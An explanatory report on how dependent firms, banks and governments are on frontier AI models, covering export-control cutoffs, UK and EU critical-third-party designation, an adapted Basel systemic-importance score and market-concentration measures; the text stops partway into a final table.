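# Systemic importance of frontier AI models and the market effects of access restrictions

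## What frontier models are and how users get access to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft contracts, answer customers and read charts, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. Companies and public bodies have built frontier models into their daily work, usually by renting access over the internet from a few firms, most of them American. The firm that trained a model can end that access, and so can a government with power over the firm. In June 2026, a United States export-control order took two of the newest models offline.

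The first question is whether frontier models have become so widely relied on, and so hard to replace, that losing them would damage whole markets or countries. The second is how access restrictions affect the firms that use the models, the firms that sell them, and everyone who deals with those firms.

### Models and their makers

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer, the company that trains it, sets those numbers by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the first stage of this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer resources, and anyone who has the file and enough computing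 power can do it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the strongest models on public sale in December 2026. All three released new flagships within ten days of one another in November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the testing firm's index of many benchmarks, with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon, with 61. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A Stanford count of notable model releases in 2025, cited in a July 2026 National Law Review article, gives the United States 59, China 35 and no other country more than eight.

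### From the chip to the customer

Suppose that a mid-sized European bank with an office in New York relies on one frontier model. Its software team uses the model to write and test code, and its customer-service department uses it to power the chat window in the bank's app. The bank buys access through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists two real financial firms, Jump Trading and Balyasny, among the named users of the frontier model Fable 5.2.

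A customer asks in the bank's app why a card payment failed. The bank's software adds instructions and the relevant account records, then sends the text to the cloud provider through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. The request specifies which model to use. The provider checks the bank's credentials and passes the text to a data centre, where chips run the model to produce a reply. The reply returns the same way and appears under the bank's logo. The customer may see no indication that another company's model wrote it.

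Suppliers bill for this traffic by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million tokens the model produces, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the question and the account records total 3,000 tokens and the reply is 400 tokens, the exchange costs the bank four cents.

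The software team spends more because it works with AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent calls the model many times during one job. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, the average task with Fable 5.2 costs $15.47, almost four hundred times as much as the customer's question. That is still small compared with a programmer's wages, so the bank's AI bill is a poor guide to how much the bank depends on the model.

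The bank relies on a supply chain in which some layers have far fewer competing firms than others. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, divides the chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It puts Nvidia's share of the market for specialised chips at over 90%. Three providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) hold nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. The market for models seems more open, with over 300 on offer, though only a handful of firms produce them. Applications are plentiful, so the bank has the most choice at the layer closest to it and less further up the chain.

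Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that all three of the large clouds sell Fable 5.2, so a customer can protect itself against a breakdown at one cloud provider by contracting with another. But all three resell the same model, subject to the developer's conditions. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced the earlier Fable 5.1 in September, it described the model as one that carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever anyone offers it. If Anthropic withdraws a model, or a government orders it to, a second cloud contract will not preserve the bank's access.

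Developers also give different customers different levels of access before any government intervenes. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

### Closed and open-weight supply

The November flagships are all closed models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists them as available only through APIs. The weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud partners, and the user receives only the output. To withdraw such a model, the developer stops accepting requests for it, and the bank's app then receives an error message instead of an answer. Developers routinely retire ageing models this way, with long notice; Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027.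 A cutoff works the same way but with little or no notice. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice in June 2026.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. Its developer cannot recall it after release. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined users can still find copies saved or posted elsewhere. Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires. This omission matters little to a bank worried about continuity, because the bank can keep running the copy it has.

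The *International AI Safety Report* sorts models by how much their developers share. Who can end the user's access changes along the way:

| How the user gets the model | What the user holds | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or website | An account | The developer |
| API, direct or through a cloud reseller | Credentials, and software built around the model | The developer or the reseller |
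| API with fine-tuning (extra training on the user's data) | The same, plus an adapted version on the supplier's servers | The developer or the reseller, and the adapted version goes too |
| Open-weight model on a rented host | A right to use the host's copy, or a copy of one's own | The host, though the user can move to another |
| Open-weight model on the user's machines | The file and the computers | No supplier |

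Even open-weight models, the last row of the table, have limits. Small ones run on a laptop and need no internet connection once downloaded. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested several sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. The largest ones need data-centre hardware, so a bank that adopts one still depends on chips and quite possibly on a cloud provider. A government can also forbid companies to run a given model, and a regulated bank will obey even though its copy still works.

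Open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones, though not by long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Ergo matched the score of Claude Fable 5, one of the two closed models that went offline in June. By this general index, anyone can now download and keep a model as capable as one the US government thought worth restricting six months earlier. The index averages many abilities, so it does not show whether Ergo matches Fable 5 in the hacking skills that worried officials.

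Safety is one argument for closed supply. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer. The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably do any of this. But the developer of a closed model has the same powers over the bank as over its other customers.

### What an export control is

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or persons. Governments use these laws to keep militarily useful items from adversaries without banning all trade in them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main set, the Export Administration Regulations. For example, a firm that wants to ship advanced chips to China applies for a licence, which the bureau grants, grants with conditions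 or refuses.

US export law has long covered more than physical goods. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that it also covers software, source code and the electronic transmission of unpublished technical data. An export can occur without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a colleague of foreign nationality, US law calls this a deemed export.

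A model behind an API fits this scheme awkwardly. When the bank's customer asks about her card, she receives text, and the weights stay where they were. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of inference, or the capability itself. If it is the weights, the bank has received nothing controlled, although a cloud provider that copied them to a data centre in Europe might need a licence. If it is inference or capability, every foreign use counts as an export, much as a foreign client obtains a consultant's expertise without the consultant leaving home. One argument for this broad reading is that a hostile user who wants help breaking into a power company needs only the model's answers, wherever the weights are stored. An argument against it is that Congress and the bureau designed these powers for separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, which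 hardly describes a service that anyone can call at any hour.

The written rules do not settle whether export controls cover remote access to a model. A January 2025 regulation put the weights of advanced closed models on the control list. Commerce announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation but, according to the National Law Review, had still not removed the text more than a year later. ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* describes a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would add remote access to the activities the export-control statute regulates. Its sponsors therefore seem to think that current law does not cover remote use, or is at least unclear about it.

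The government has already acted on the broad reading. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Such an order would bar the bank's staff in Europe and the Dutch programmer in its New York office. It would not bar the American at the next desk, but a developer that cannot tell the two apart would have to block the American too.

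### How dependence and restriction are linked

A supplier is systemically important when its failure would seriously harm a whole system, not just its own customers and owners. Financial authorities have formal tests for this. A model can be systemically important even when nobody restricts access to it. Its systemic importance limits how much damage a restriction could do, though a restriction can be expensive without harming the whole system.

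When a bank loses access to its AI model, the harm depends on how long each job can wait and how long the bank needs to replace the model. Customer service can wait perhaps an hour before telephone queues become a problem. The software team can wait for days, unless it is halfway through repairing a security flaw. If another model takes over within the hour, the disruption is limited to an awkward morning and some weaker answers. If the bank needs three weeks to test a replacement and satisfy its own risk managers, the damage is serious, and it grows with the amount of work that staff can no longer do by hand.

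That problem would still affect only one bank. It becomes systemic only if many institutions face it at once, which is more likely if they rely on the same model. A shared fallback model could also fail them if its supplier lacks the chips to serve them all simultaneously. Deep dependence and slow replacement are both necessary for a systemic problem. Losing a model that every bank uses but can replace within hours would be a nuisance.

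Access restrictions in turn change how much customers depend on a model. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France argued that American AI companies, as well as the economies that build on them, would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review. A customer who takes that warning seriously keeps a second model ready or moves some work to an open-weight one. A cutoff would then harm that customer less, but the American developer loses some of its business before any cutoff occurs.

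## How authorities decide that a supplier is systemically important

Banks face the most detailed test of systemic importance. When a very large bank fails, the losses reach people and firms that never dealt with it. Governments have therefore tended to rescue such banks, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international standards for bank supervision, cites both problems as reasons to identify these banks and make them hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

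### The Basel score for banks

The Committee measures how much a bank's failure would damage the world economy and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. A cautious bank therefore scores as high as a reckless one with the same business. Separating harm from likelihood is useful for AI models too, because the chance of another cutoff and the harm it would cause depend on quite different things.

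Each bank gets a score in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the total.

| Category | What regulators measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | Other banks cannot quickly take over a very large business |
| Interconnectedness | Sums owed to and by other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | Trouble spreads along contracts |
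| Substitutability | Client assets in safekeeping (custody), payments, underwriting of new shares and bonds, trading volume | Customers lose services that few others provide |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale | A complicated bank takes longer to wind up |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | Authorities in several countries must coordinate |

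For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000. The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the sample's exposures gets 300 points for size. They then average the indicators within each category, and average the five categories:

$$S_b = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\,\sum_{i \in c} w_i \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{x_{b,i}}{\sum_k x_{k,i}}$$

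Here $x_{b,i}$ is the amount that bank $b$ reports for indicator $i$, the sum in the denominator runs over every bank $k$ in the sample, and $w_i$ is the indicator's weight within its category $c$. The weights within each category are equal except in substitutability, where custody and payments count for a third each and underwriting and trading for a sixth each. The sample is the world's 75 largest banks, plus any others that were on the previous year's list or that national supervisors add.

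A bank that scores above 130 is a global systemically important bank. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* divides scores above that cutoff into bands of 100 points, and the capital surcharge rises from 1% in the lowest band to 3.5% in the fifth. A bank with 1.3% of the sample total on every indicator would score exactly 130. On the size indicator, 1.3% was about €1.46 trillion of exposures at the end of 2024. Supervisors can add a bank below the cutoff, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries, publishes the results, and its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* contains 29 banks.

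The formula leaves out one adjustment, a 500-point cap on the substitutability category. The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* shows the cap's effect on an invented bank that looks after a fifth of all client assets in the sample. The bank scores 837 for substitutability, which the cap reduces to 500, giving a final score of 283. Without the cap, its final score would be 350, which would put it one band higher and raise its surcharge from 1.5% to 2%.

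The Committee added the cap because the substitutability category had raised the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than the Committee intended. It has since said that it would look for another way to measure substitutability so that it could drop the cap. Regulators have therefore not settled how much weight to give substitutability, even for banks, on which they have years of data.

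### The tests for suppliers

Most Basel indicators make little sense for a technology supplier. A cloud company does not take deposits or underwrite bonds, and its failure does harm mainly by stopping other firms' work, which extra capital would not restart. The UK and the EU have therefore written separate tests for suppliers to the financial sector, and neither test compares a score with a published cutoff.

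In the UK, such a supplier is a critical third party. The test is in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, under *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties*. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In forming that opinion it must consider two factors:

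- how material the services are to essential activities, wherever anyone carries them out
- how many financial firms the supplier serves, and of what type

An activity is essential if the UK economy, financial stability or confidence in the financial system depends on it. But the Treasury can designate a supplier only if the threat is to the financial system. If a developer's models ran hospital bookings across the country but nothing in finance, the Treasury could not designate the developer under this law, whatever the effect on patients.

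The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from three regulators, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes how the regulators reach a recommendation. They first assess concentration by counting the firms that use a supplier and checking whether any of those firms are systemically important themselves. Concentration alone does not prove a systemic risk, so they next assess materiality by looking for ways trouble with the service could start, grow or spread in the financial system. Finally, they consider other drivers of systemic impact.

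The materiality step requires more than a customer's own view that it needs the service. The European bank from the previous section, whose programmers rely on one frontier model, may well rate that model as material to its own operations. The regulators would still need to identify how the bank's trouble, or the same trouble at many banks, could disrupt the financial system.

According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), a designation takes about six months from recommendation to decision, and the supplier usually has three of those months to make its case. Developers replace their flagship models about as fast, but a designation would carry over from one model to the next because the Treasury designates the company rather than the product. The Treasury can also remove a designation when a supplier no longer meets the test.

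The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers suppliers of information and communications technology to financial firms. Three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, run the process together. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the securities authority, describes three steps. The authorities first collected the registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. They then assessed each provider's systemic importance, its support for critical or important functions, and how easily customers could replace its services. Providers they judged critical could respond before the final decision.

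Substitutability is an explicit criterion in the EU test but not in the UK statute, although the regulators could consider it under their category of other drivers. The difference matters for frontier models because a test based only on how many firms use a model, and for what, would treat a model that users can replace in an hour the same as one that takes them a month to replace.

The EU registers also give authorities there a systematic record of who buys what from whom, which the UK is still building. Thomas reports in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that UK banks, insurers and larger credit unions must report material supplier arrangements in a standard form from March 2027, and that regulators will use the data for future recommendations. Without such records, regulators can easily miss a company that supplies financial firms through other suppliers, as model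 developers often do.

### Designations to date

The EU authorities published their list of 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). It also includes data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

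The first UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury chose one company from each of the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (in Microsoft's case, its Irish operating company). In a letter quoted in Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*, it described them as the largest cloud suppliers to the UK financial sector. On 17 November it added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This second group extends the regime beyond cloud computing to investment-management technology and payments, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

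Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine suppliers designated in the UK or the 19 in the EU. The UK list omits them even though a Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had already called for major AI providers to be designated before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters.

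No authority has yet designated a company on the grounds that financial firms depend on its AI models. Google and Amazon both train models, but the UK designations apply to the companies in each group that sign cloud contracts in the region, and the Treasury chose those companies as cloud suppliers.

Designation imposes duties, but it is not a licence or a mark of quality. A UK critical third party must assess its own compliance within three months and then every year. It must also test whether it could keep important services running in severe but plausible scenarios, and report incidents to the regulators and affected customers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

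### Models resold through a cloud

The public documents do not make clear whether designating a cloud company covers the frontier models it resells. The Treasury designates a whole company, but the regulators oversee only the systemic services it provides to the financial sector. The Treasury tells each company which of its services it considers material, in a letter that it need not publish. If that letter includes the service through which banks call AI models, the regulators can set resilience rules for that service. If the letter lists only storage and computing, resold models are probably outside the regime, except where a listed service cannot run without one.

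The UK rules could also reach a model developer through the supply chain. They cover key nth-party providers, which are companies further up the chain that are essential to delivering a systemic service. JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties* explains that the regulators widened the definition to include every such provider. If the regulators decided that Amazon's model-hosting service was systemic, and banks used it mainly for Anthropic's models, Anthropic would seem to fit the definition. Amazon would then have to identify and manage the risk of losing Anthropic as a supplier, but the regulators would have no direct relationship with Anthropic.

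The regulators can more easily get information about Google's own models because, according to Thomas, they can demand it from companies connected with a designated supplier, including others in its group. They could therefore question the part of Google that trains Gemini about the models that Google Cloud sells to banks.

Even full coverage would not have kept Fable 5 online in June, because UK regulators can make a cloud company plan for a model's withdrawal but can't overrule a foreign government that orders the withdrawal.

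In the EU, the three supervisory authorities issued a statement on frontier AI on 31 July 2026. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement tells financial firms how to manage technology risks from frontier models and places no new legal duties on developers. It affects developers indirectly, because DORA already obliges financial firms to include terms on business continuity, data return and termination in their technology contracts. A developer that sells to an EU bank will therefore find many of these demands in its contract.

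### Two meanings of "systemic"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the word "systemic", but for a different purpose. It defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As adopted, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The concern is that such a model could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but none of these duties requires the developer to keep the model available.

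A model can be dangerous in this sense before anyone depends on it. A new model trained with enough compute to pass the threshold could belong to the class as soon as its developer offers it for sale, but few customers would notice if the developer withdrew it the next day. Conversely, a small, older model that sorts payment messages for hundreds of banks might be harmless and far below the threshold, yet its sudden loss could delay payments across a country.

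The two meanings overlap a little. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and it may consider, among other things, whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That number measures how far a fault could spread, but not how many of those businesses would be in trouble without the model, or for how long.

A government has a reason to restrict a dangerous model, but the restriction does more harm when many users depend on the model. US officials took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of what the models could do. A financial regulator concerned only with continuity of supply would have wanted them kept running.

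### Scoring three imaginary developers

No authority has published a Basel-style score for model developers, but one is easy enough to construct, and doing so shows what such a score could and could not establish. Suppose that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make up the whole market. Alder and Birch sell general models to almost everyone. Cedar is smaller, and its customers use its model for specialised work that other models do badly, such as checking the code of payment systems. The table gives each developer's share of the total for one adapted indicator per category. All the figures are invented.

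| Category | Adapted indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Customers' spending on the models | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Interconnectedness | Other companies' software products built on the models | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Substitutability | Daily hours of work that customers could not move to another model within a week | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Complexity | Versions adapted to a customer's own data | 35% | 35% | 30% |
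| Cross-border activity | Spending by customers outside the developer's home country | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With equal weights and no cap, Alder's score is (5,000 + 4,500 + 2,000 + 3,500 + 5,000) ÷ 5 = 4,000 points. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two developers and for different treatments of substitutability. Where substitutability gets a larger weight, the other four categories share the rest equally.

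| Treatment of substitutability | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% weight, no cap | 4,000 | 3,300 | 2,700 |
| 20% weight, 500-point cap | 3,700 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| 40% weight, no cap | 3,500 | 2,975 | 3,525 |
| 60% weight, no cap | 3,000 | 2,650 | 4,350 |

Cedar ranks last under Basel's weights but first if substitutability counts for about 40% or more of the score. The cap puts Cedar further behind, because all three developers exceed 500 points for substitutability and so get the same credit for it. A regulator who copied the bank method in full would therefore miss the one way in which Cedar stands out.

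There is a good argument for the heavier weight. Creditors lose money when a bank fails, and confidence in other banks falls, so size and connections matter in their own right. The immediate loss from a model outage is the work that nobody can do without the model. But that work is the hardest of the five indicators to measure, and the result depends on how long customers have to move it. If the table counted work that customers could not move within an hour, all the customer-service chats running on Alder's model might count too, and Cedar's lead in the category could disappear.

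These scores can't show that any of the three developers is systemically important, whatever the weights. All three score more than ten times Basel's cutoff of 130 because the sample is so small. Without a cap, the scores in any sample add up to 10,000, so three developers average 3,333 points whatever they sell. A sample of 75 banks averages about 133, so a cutoff of 130 can separate larger banks from smaller ones, but it isn't useful for a sample of three.

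The shares also don't show the total amount of work. If hard-to-move work worldwide came to ten hours a day and Cedar's customers did six of them, Cedar would get 6,000 points for substitutability. It would get the same score if the total were ten million hours and its customers did the same share. A regulator could use the scores to rank developers and decide which to examine first. To judge whether losing Cedar would harm a whole system, the regulator would need absolute figures for how much essential work would stop and for how long.

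## How much firms, banks and governments depend on frontier models

Dependence on AI models has four aspects that are easy to confuse. Use is the share of organisations that have a model at all. Intensity is how much they spend on it and how much work they send to it. Criticality is whether an essential function stops when the model fails. Concentration is how few suppliers provide the models. A chatbot that a bank's whole staff use to tidy up emails has almost no criticality. A bank that screens its payments for fraud with a single model may have only a dozen people working with it, but payments could stop within hours if the model failed.

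Statisticians know most about use and least about criticality, which matters most for systemic importance.

### Use

Recent estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from a nationally representative survey of American firms, which the Census Bureau summarises in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, also weights the firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the firms' answers with those of workers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a poll by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company.

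| Reported by | Who | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, December 2025 to May 2026 | The firm says it uses AI | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in at least one business function | 32% |
| Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Benaich, from Ramp | US businesses among Ramp's customers, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
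| Benaich, from McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular AI use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

These figures are compatible because the unweighted Census figure counts a two-person plumbing firm the same as a large bank, and large firms use AI more. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. In McKinsey's sample, 36% of respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The employment-weighted figure is probably the better guide to whether losing AI would harm an economy, because large firms do more of the work that others rely on.

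In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the rise in reported AI use across that date may come from the new wording. All five estimates also cover AI in general, so none shows how many firms use a frontier model rather than an older or smaller one.

Financial firms report higher use. In a Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 UK firms, published in October 2026, 86% said they used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022 (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms. The Census survey puts AI use in American finance and insurance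 at only 33.9%.

### Spending and volume

Developers' revenue shows that businesses now buy AI on a large scale. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from metered use rather than flat subscriptions, according to its share prospectus as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI, which also has a very large consumer business, expects $35 billion for the whole year.

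Of the more than 70,000 American businesses whose payments Ramp tracks, 1% account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic (Freedom Bunker, *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026). The top 1% of firms by AI spending paid $9,568 per employee per month in September, while the median venture-backed startup paid $76 and the median private-equity-owned firm paid $7 (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*). So most firms that use AI could probably lose it without much trouble, but a few have built their business on it.

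If those few are mostly young software companies, a cutoff would hurt their investors and staff first, but the harm could spread further if they sell software that hospitals and banks rely on. Ramp's published totals don't show which is the case.

Spending is also a poor measure of how dependence changes over time, because prices are falling. If the price per token halves and a firm's bill stays flat, the firm is using twice as many tokens. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by just 1.5% across August and September 2026, while the number of tokens they used kept rising.

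In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI use. The volume of use alone cannot establish this, so Stevens looks at how use changes at weekends. If agents worked around the clock without human direction, businesses' token use would fall less at weekends than their other activity. But Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%).

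The weekend test would miss some unattended work. An agent that answers customers may have little to do on Sundays because few customers write in, and a programmer may start an agent on a weekday morning and not check it until the evening. Some evidence suggests that users delegate more than they used to. Anthropic's own study of how people use its models found that the share of use in which they delegate a task outright rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). This rise and the weekend finding can both be true if staff delegate larger jobs during office hours.

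### Criticality in four kinds of work

**Software development.** The Cambridge survey of 352 financial firms, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, found that software engineering was the most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment and another 33% developing it. Losing the model would have a modest immediate effect, because finished programs can run without the model that wrote them. New features would be delayed, but urgent repairs are the more serious problem. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is increasingly ineffective. A team that loses its model during a security emergency may therefore have to repair code that nobody on the team has read closely.

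**Finance.** UK firms rate some of their AI systems as highly material, and outside suppliers' share of these has risen from 35% in 2024 to the 53% mentioned earlier. The ten respondents with the most AI run 62% of all highly material systems, so criticality in UK finance is largely a matter of what happens at a few big institutions. But most of the AI agents that firms use have limited authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

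| What the agents may do | Share of firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. If the models behind firms' agents disappeared, most firms would lose advice and speed, but staff would still make the decisions. The rule-bound agents are more worrying because nearly half of the firms have them and they act without a person deciding each case. The survey's published findings do not show which essential services, if any, would stop without them.

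**Cyber defence.** In September 2026 the FCA published a review of how financial firms use frontier models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms said that the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, workflows and controls around it (the "harness"). A firm that loses its model keeps its harness and may be able to connect another model to it. But delay is more harmful in defence than in most other work, because attackers who still have a capable model will not wait. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of respondents expected the hacking abilities of frontier models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. That figure is a forecast about threats and does not show how many defences would fail without a particular model.

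There is even less evidence about governments' dependence. The Cambridge survey also covered 130 central banks and financial regulators, for many of which the main models come from abroad. In this group, 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation model, meaning a general model on which others build applications. About four-fifths were still exploring or piloting AI, so few would have to stop work if they lost access to it. The sample contains no hospitals, benefit offices or courts, where an outage could affect the public much more directly.

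The FCA's plans suggest how a public body could become more dependent on AI. The regulator is building AI tools to oversee 60,000 firms that come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Staff who lose an AI tool can often return to their earlier way of working, but the FCA would have no earlier method to return to if it used the tools from the start and never hired enough people to supervise these firms by hand.

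### Market concentration and the Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, measures how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of their market shares in percent:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of company $i$ and $n$ is the number of companies. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a company with 40% of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as one with 10%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

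Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm, estimated each developer's share of the models businesses regularly used in mid-2025. Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. These five developers contribute 2,131. The remaining 13% adds almost nothing if many tiny companies share it and 169 if one company has it all, so the index is between 2,131 and 2,300.

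*Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* (Bowling, 2026) reports Menlo's later figures, which put Anthropic at 40% of businesses' spending on model APIs, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Another venture-capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%. The technology chiefs it surveyed expected 2026 shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

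| Shares used | Lowest possible index | Highest possible index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
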